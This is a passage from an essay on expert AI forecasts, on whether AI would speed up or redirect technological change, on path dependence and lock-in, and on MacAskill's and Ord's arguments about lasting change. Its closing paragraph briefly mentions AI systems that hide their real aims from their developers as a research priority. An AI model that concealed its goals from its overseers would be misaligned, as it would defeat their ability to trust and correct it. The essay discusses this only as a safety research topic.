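In the rapid case, AI experts forecast output growth of 5.3 per cent and economists forecast 3.5 per cent. Both groups forecast the same productivity growth, so the AI experts' extra output would have to come mainly from more machines rather than better technology. That would fit the models in which AI automates production, but respondents may not have checked their output and productivity forecasts against each other.

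Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, not about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, where disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 per cent of the variation and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3 per cent. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

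Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 2.6 per cent in the moderate scenario and 3.3 per cent in the rapid one. One gives the rapid scenario a 7 per cent chance, while the other gives it 20 per cent and lowers the moderate scenario's probability by the same amount. Their overall growth forecasts would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. By comparison, the middle half of economists' forecasts for the moderate scenario alone ran from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent, a range of 0.8 points.

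This depends on rapid AI adding so little to growth. If both economists expected rapid AI to bring 30 per cent growth, the same difference in odds would make their forecasts differ by about 3.6 percentage points. Cunningham may therefore be right about people who take explosive growth seriously, but few of them seem to have been in the sample.

### The effect of wording

Small changes in how a question is asked can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be able to do every job. The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks but only in 2116 for jobs, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Among researchers asked about tasks, those who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it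 about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance by particular years put it 34 years away.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, as a series of surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. In the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent. A reader objected that this misreported the question, and the Institute later corrected its description.

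*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the slow scenario assumes advances that are in dispute, such as capable household robots. Respondents who expected less progress still had to choose among the three scenarios. Karger and colleagues' slow scenario has a similar problem because it includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

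Advances in AI have often come sooner than experts expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022, AI researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. In a LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though the set of problems changes over time.

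LEAP's experts also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put it at about 30 per cent or less and a quarter at about 81 per cent or more, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If the chance was the same each year, these figures imply about 2 and 10 per cent a year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year after the survey. Even the more confident experts would have been surprised by the date, though one event cannot prove a probability wrong.

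The errors have gone in both directions. Of 18 tasks for which AI researchers predicted dates in 2016, later rounds of the survey pushed back the dates for 15. Forecasts for a single year have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI.

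This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will need decades to acquire some ability, but a much weaker reason to doubt the economists, who disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to growth. Nobody can check even their nearest-term forecast, for 2025–2029, until the end of 2029.

### Pace, dates and almost nothing about order

None of these surveys asks directly whether AI would change the order or mix of technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent surveys cover when AI will reach particular abilities, how large its effects will be and what harm it might do. For example, the median expert in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Institute asked 8 experts and 10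 superforecasters how much AI progress might accelerate, which is also a question about pace.

Karger and colleagues asked about the mix of jobs. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect care and service work to make up 57 per cent of the labour force by 2050, up from 46 per cent, and blue-collar work to fall from 13 to 8 per cent. But many different inventions could produce that mix of jobs, so these forecasts don't show which technologies the economists expect.

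The closest thing to a forecast of the order of advances comes from the AI researchers, who estimated in 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Their combined answers implied that AI would be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved several such problems in 2026, so the 20-year gap could be right only if AI had been able to write a bestseller by about 2006. Each researcher gave dates for only four tasks, so few can have considered this order as a whole. Still, the mistake suggests that experts may be no better at predicting the order of advances than their dates.

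Some respondents seem to expect uneven progress. Karger and colleagues report that people whose written explanations departed from the scenarios most often assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The survey asked for only one figure for technological progress, so respondents could not express that view as a forecast about technology. These surveys are therefore evidence about acceleration and possible discontinuities, but they cannot show that experts expect the same technologies to arrive in the same order.

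### Questions that would separate acceleration from redirection

Forecasters could answer questions about order and mix if survey designers made them specific enough. Here are three, with outcomes that anyone could check:

| Question | Sign of acceleration | Sign of redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Of 20 milestones in unrelated fields, what share of pairs will have arrived in the reverse of the expected order by 2040? | Most milestones arrive early, but few pairs are reversed | Many pairs are reversed, whether or not the milestones arrive early |
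| How much will each technology field's share of patents change between 2025 and 2035? | Patents rise sharply, but shares change no more than in 2015–2025 | Shares change much more than in 2015–2025 |
| How many new drugs will the US Food and Drug Administration approve in 2036–2040, and what share will work in a way no approved drug did before? | Approvals at least double, but the share stays within 5 percentage points of its 2021–2025 level | The share moves by more than 10 points |

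Specialists would first publish when they would expect each milestone to arrive if AI stopped improving. The milestones might include a new class of antibiotic, a battery below a certain price and a robot that can wire a house. Twenty milestones make 190 pairs, but only pairs with expected dates at least five years apart should count, because small forecasting errors could easily reverse the order of the others. A pair would count as reversed if the milestone expected later arrived first, and would be excluded if neither had arrived by 2040.

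The World Intellectual Property Organization already sorts patents into 35 fields. Adding up the gains of every field whose share grew would give a single figure for the shift between fields. If three fields went from 50, 30 and 20 per cent of patents to 40, 30 and 30, the shift would be 10 percentage points. AI could make it cheap to file weak patents, so the count should include only inventions patented in America, Europe and Japan.

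Forecasters should answer each question twice, once assuming slow progress in AI and once assuming rapid progress. A forecaster who expects 20 per cent of pairs to be reversed under slow progress and 22 per cent under rapid progress, but with much earlier dates, expects AI mainly to speed up technological change. If the second figure were 45 per cent, the forecaster would be expecting AI to alter its course. Only one scenario can come true, so the outcome would test only half of each forecast. Applying the same count to old lists of expected technologies would show how many reversals to expect from ordinary forecasting errors.

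The milestones can only include technologies that people have already thought of. The patent question would also cover unforeseen inventions, but it would miss a change of direction within a single field. The drug question covers one field in more depth, but its answer would arrive last.

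## Whether a changed path stays changed

Suppose AI reverses the order of two inventions, so that a new battery arrives ten years before a new antibiotic instead of ten years after. A century later, people have both. The reversal then matters only if it had effects that are hard to undo, such as cities designed around the battery or deaths from an epidemic that the antibiotic came too late to stop.

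### The case that everything gets invented anyway

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding one line of research may bring certain capabilities sooner, but the neglected ones should still follow, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theories eventually make the direct route easy enough to need only a small effort. On this view, the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future, just as a traveller's final destination can be easier to predict than where they will be in an hour.

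The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or if people could develop some technology but never did, even though research continued elsewhere. Nobody can test the conjecture directly, because it sets no deadline.

It is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns capabilities rather than particular technologies. A country that moves its freight by rail and one that moves it by road have much the same capability, but different industries, cities and research laboratories. Bostrom adds that people may gain a capability and never use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

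### Inventors with the same idea

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US Patent Office for almost identical telephones. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that manufacturers still use to smelt aluminium. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, conclude from such cases that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. (They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.)

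The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, but a list of examples does not show how common they are. The same article reports tentative estimates by the economist Matt Clancy that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that chance stayed constant, it would take about 83 years for half of all inventions to be reinvented. These figures probably understate how replaceable inventors are, because most people stop looking for something once they hear it has been found.

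*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), a study of more than 40 million papers, finds that breakthroughs tend to be made independently more than once. It counts papers as the same discovery if they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations. Two papers can make an older one obsolete for different reasons, so this method may overcount multiple discoveries.

Using coincidences as evidence has a more basic problem. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and knew the same telegraph technology. Their case suggests that the next step is often predictable once the earlier steps have happened, but it is weak evidence about whether those earlier steps could have gone differently.

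Societies that developed apart are a better test. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. But they had no iron tools and did not use wheels for transport. *No True Scotland*, an essay in the newsletter criticalmaas, warns that the argument becomes circular if historians count only societies with a familiar set of technologies as civilisations. Cahokia, for instance, was a complex and powerful North American society without writing.

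### Competition as a filter

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own logic and carries society along with it. Many historians and sociologists reject it because when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing over rival designs, with no certainty about which will win. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he thinks the two sides have mostly been studying different scales. Wind causes the ripples on a bay and the Moon causes its tides, so a scientist who studies only ripples could easily miss the Moon's effect.

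Dafoe argues that military and economic competition is the main force at the larger scale. A society can ignore a new technology indefinitely unless a rival gains an advantage by using it. The society must then adopt the technology too or risk losing its resources to the rival.

Japan is his main example. Its Tokugawa rulers, who held power for about 250 years, brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Guns never disappeared completely, and farmers still used them against wild animals. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan industrialised as fast as it could. Its earlier choice had lasted for generations, until someone arrived who was strong enough to overrule it.

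This is a good argument for convergence when a technology offers a large advantage and has no substitute. Barnett and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that countries could limit nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also generate electricity, whereas nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. But many jobs can be done in several ways, which leaves much room for redirection. Competition also selects only from technologies that exist, so a design that needed twenty years of development to become excellent cannot win if nobody funded that work.

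### When a small lead grows

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Each driver has more reason to choose the left if most others are on the left. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, but a dog running into the road on the first day might determine which side that is.

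The drivers may end up on the worse side. A small reward for switching will not move them, and nobody could have predicted the outcome from their preferences alone. The effects of early chance events do not average out. Arthur found that all this can happen with any technology that has increasing returns, which means it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Aircraft, for example, improve as engineers learn from flying them. Hydroelectric power tends to have the opposite property, because builders use the best dam sites first. When each technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, buyers turn to the alternatives, and early chance events have no lasting effect.

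Sensible choices can lead to a poor result. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value with each adoption, while B would start at 8 and gain 3 with each adoption. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer, because B still has no users and is worth only 8. If the first two buyers had chosen B instead, it would have been worth 14 to the third, who gets only 12 from A.

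In Arthur's main model, half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer the other choose the leader. If this takes a lead of five users, the first buyer raises the chosen technology's chance of taking over from 50 to 60 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 80 per cent. A later version, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that buyers who try to anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in more likely.

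### Two balls in an urn

An urn can show the effect of early events more simply. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Many times over, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each colour stands for a technology, and each added ball for another adoption.

If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which would make red's share 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which would make it 1/2. The average is:

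2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The same calculation applies to every later draw, so red's expected final share stays at two-thirds. The actual share could be almost anything, but red now has a three in four chance of ending up with the majority, up from an even chance before the first draw.

An extra red ball matters much less if it arrives later:

| Balls already in the urn | Red's expected final share after one extra red ball |
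|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 66.7% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 54.5% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% |

Drawing a ball every minute instead of every year is pure acceleration, because the shares settle sooner but the odds stay the same. If something tilts the first draw so that it is red 80 per cent of the time, however, red's expected final share rises to 60 per cent, even if nothing tilts the later draws. AI could tilt the early draws in this way if it speeds up some fields more than others, or if it works best on subjects with plenty of data and so attracts research to them that produces more data.

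Faster drawing does matter to anyone who wants to intervene. If the first ten draws take ten years, a government has time to notice that red is pulling ahead and pay to add some blue balls. If they take one year, the government may not notice until there are a hundred balls in the urn.

An early lead need not become a monopoly. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses an urn model to re-examine the common claim that a small lead puts a firm on course for monopoly. Market shares in the urn model usually settle somewhere between zero and 100%, whereas in Arthur's model one technology takes every new buyer. Both models also leave out new rivals. VHS video recorders beat Betamax in the 1980s, but that stopped mattering when DVDs replaced tapes. If AI brings replacements sooner, it could shorten many lock-ins.

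### Typewriters and reactors

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, introduced on typewriters in the 1870s. In 1985 Paul David argued that it had survived through increasing returns, because typists learned the layout most offices used and offices bought machines that typists already knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which retrained typists' extra speed covered the cost of their retraining within about ten days.

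Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in 1990. They found that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak, a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who received extra training on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have called that test biased too, but other studies found that his layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

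Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about efficiency. If the alternative was hardly any better, QWERTY is a poor example of a market staying with a much worse design. It still illustrates persistence, since most English-language keyboards have kept a letter order chosen about 150 years ago. But the choice of layout has had little effect on the course of technology, because people can type on either keyboard.

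Nuclear reactors are a more important case. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. The US Navy chose this type for submarines in the early 1950s because it was compact, which matters much less in a power station. When the American government wanted a civilian reactor quickly, the Navy's engineers and suppliers already had experience with light water. Subsidies then helped American companies sell light-water reactors in Europe. France gave up its own gas-cooled, graphite-based design in 1969, and most of the world's reactors now use light water.

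Cowan thought light water may not have been the best choice. Nobody can be sure, because the alternatives never got as much money and practice. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen.

Dafoe thinks people often overstate path dependence. Early electric cars might have lost to petrol cars even with much more investment, because batteries were not good enough. The reactor case is harder to dismiss, because the rival designs did work. AI could weaken this kind of lock-in if simulations can replace years of operating experience, because engineers could improve a neglected design before anyone had built it on a large scale. AI would do less to overcome the cost of replacing existing plants, suppliers and safety rules.

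Clancy's intermediate position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* fits these cases well. He thinks policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms would appear eventually. Inventors can combine existing ideas in far more ways than they will ever try, and technologies that get an early lead tend to keep it, which favours path dependence. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes.

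### Power that never changes hands

Even 150 years is short compared with how long civilisation might last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers the objection that the effects of what people do now, short of human extinction, will eventually fade. He argues that several developments likely enough to plan for could make some effects last about as long as civilisation does.

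One thing that could keep a changed path in place is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. Officials could periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had its goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

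Other technologies could stop values from changing as one generation replaces another. Rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies. People might design their successors to share their beliefs, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could change those beliefs. Some common causes of upheaval could also disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled them first might keep them.

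MacAskill also expects society to approach technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it could, so his argument is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture. Two histories could arrive at the same capabilities but use them differently, because different people with different values controlled them. If AGI came before reliable ways to verify treaties, for example, one country might dominate the rest, but if it came after them, several countries might share power.

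A ruler could build a permanent system in stages. Suppose a world government can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of failure declines. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the government has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

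The obvious objection is that no regime has come close to lasting this long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. That is fair, but a roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison works only if the causes of political change will also weaken. His examples of purges and religious persecution show that rulers often want to entrench themselves, which few people would deny, but they are much weaker evidence that rulers can succeed for thousands of years.

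In a comment on Forethought's summary of the argument, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a reader asks what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values competed. Natural selection might then keep changing which values survive. MacAskill's case for stability would hold only if one power won, the powers made binding treaties, or defence stayed much easier than attack. He acknowledges that past periods when defenders had the advantage were temporary.

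The meaning of a constitution may also be hard to preserve. An AGI that enforced a rule about "persons" would have to decide whether it covered digital copies and newly designed beings, and consulting the original version would not help if its authors had never considered the question. The AGI might follow the constitution faithfully and still take society in a direction its authors did not intend.

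MacAskill is not confident that any particular mechanism will appear. Overall, he thinks events this century will reduce the variance in how good the long-run future could be by about a third. Some version of his argument seems plausible, but the size of the effect is largely guesswork.

### Ord's four kinds of change

Ord asks what four kinds of lasting change would be worth. He represents the value per year of humanity's situation as a curve, v(t), and the total value of the future as the area under it. An advancement moves the curve earlier by a fixed time. A speed-up compresses it in time, so the lead over the old path keeps growing. A gain raises it by a fixed amount at every date, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage.

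Suppose the future will last 1,000 years and its value will rise steadily from 1 unit a year to 11. The average is 6, so the total is 6,000. These are the effects of four small changes:

| Change | New curve | If humanity's end date stays fixed | If the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | v(t + 1) | +10 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | v(1.01t) | +50 | −59 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | v(t) + 0.01 | +10 | Does not apply |
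| Enhancement of 1 per cent | 1.01 × v(t) | +60 | Does not apply |

The advancement is worth 10 because humanity skips a year at the present value of 1 and gets an extra year at the final value of 11. This gain does not depend on how long the future lasts. If the future lasted 2,000 years and its annual value still rose from 1 to 11, the other three changes would be worth twice as much with a fixed end date, but the advancement would still be worth 10.

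Ord stresses that a change is lasting only if it would not have happened later anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery usually just brings it forward, because somebody else would have made it eventually. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks the first farmers probably brought progress forward rather than permanently speeding it up. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, which makes it a better candidate for a permanent speed-up. The more strongly inventors converge on the same technologies, the harder it is for any one of them to change more than the date a technology arrives.

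### Whether progress brings the end closer

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, covers the last column of the table. Economists often treat faster progress as a lasting benefit because it lets people reach better living standards sooner. Ord points out that this assumes either that the future is endless or that faster progress does not change when it ends.

If the Sun or an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, advancing all progress by a year gives humanity one more year at the highest standard it reaches. But if humanity will end soon after it discovers some extremely destructive weapon, the same advance makes both the discovery and the end come a year earlier. People then live through the same history with one year missing, which Ord compares to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better.

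Ord argues that the value of progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, a question its supporters rarely discuss. He does not claim that progress is bad. The end date could depend partly on progress and partly on outside events. Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, though Ord thinks the natural risk of extinction is small and that technology seems to have added larger risks. His formulas are for small changes, so they apply only loosely to AI that fits a century of progress into a decade. But even at that scale, if the danger comes from the technologies themselves, reaching all of them sooner does not make humanity safer.

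### Protection before danger

One possible answer is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which inventors could have had ready before the car. Researchers can also prepare a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make a cleaner substitute cheap enough that people never come to depend on the original.

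The strategy assumes that people can change the order of inventions, at least for a while, and that the order can affect what happens. It can work even if the same technologies are all invented eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and the protection against it in year 25, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is about 10 per cent. Moving the protection to year 18 removes that risk, even though people would have both technologies by year 25 either way.

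Uniform acceleration has a less certain effect. If everything happens ten times as fast, the gap shrinks from five years to six months. The risk falls to about 1 per cent if it depends on calendar time, as with a natural epidemic. But if people also try to misuse the technology ten times as often, the risk stays at about 10 per cent.

Barnett and colleagues would expect attempts to steer technology to achieve little beyond delay. Luke Drago argues in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, that differential development is achievable. Even a delay may be enough if it covers the dangerous period.

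Dafoe considers the idea very important but has doubts about how often it will work. Somebody has to find two lines of research that are both ready to advance, then predict what each will lead to, including later inventions. Finding them is difficult because companies are already searching for the next workable step. Predicting the results is easier for a seat belt or a vaccine, which has a narrow purpose, than for a new source of energy.

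The protective technology might also have arrived anyway. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them the method might still have arrived, roughly two years later, because companies needed it to make useful products. It also made AI more commercially valuable, so it may have sped up the development of the systems it was meant to make safer.

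Dafoe therefore favours safety research that the market would not provide in time. One candidate is work on AI systems that hide their real aims from their developers. Companies may have little commercial reason to work on that problem until such systems exist, which may leave very little time to solve it.
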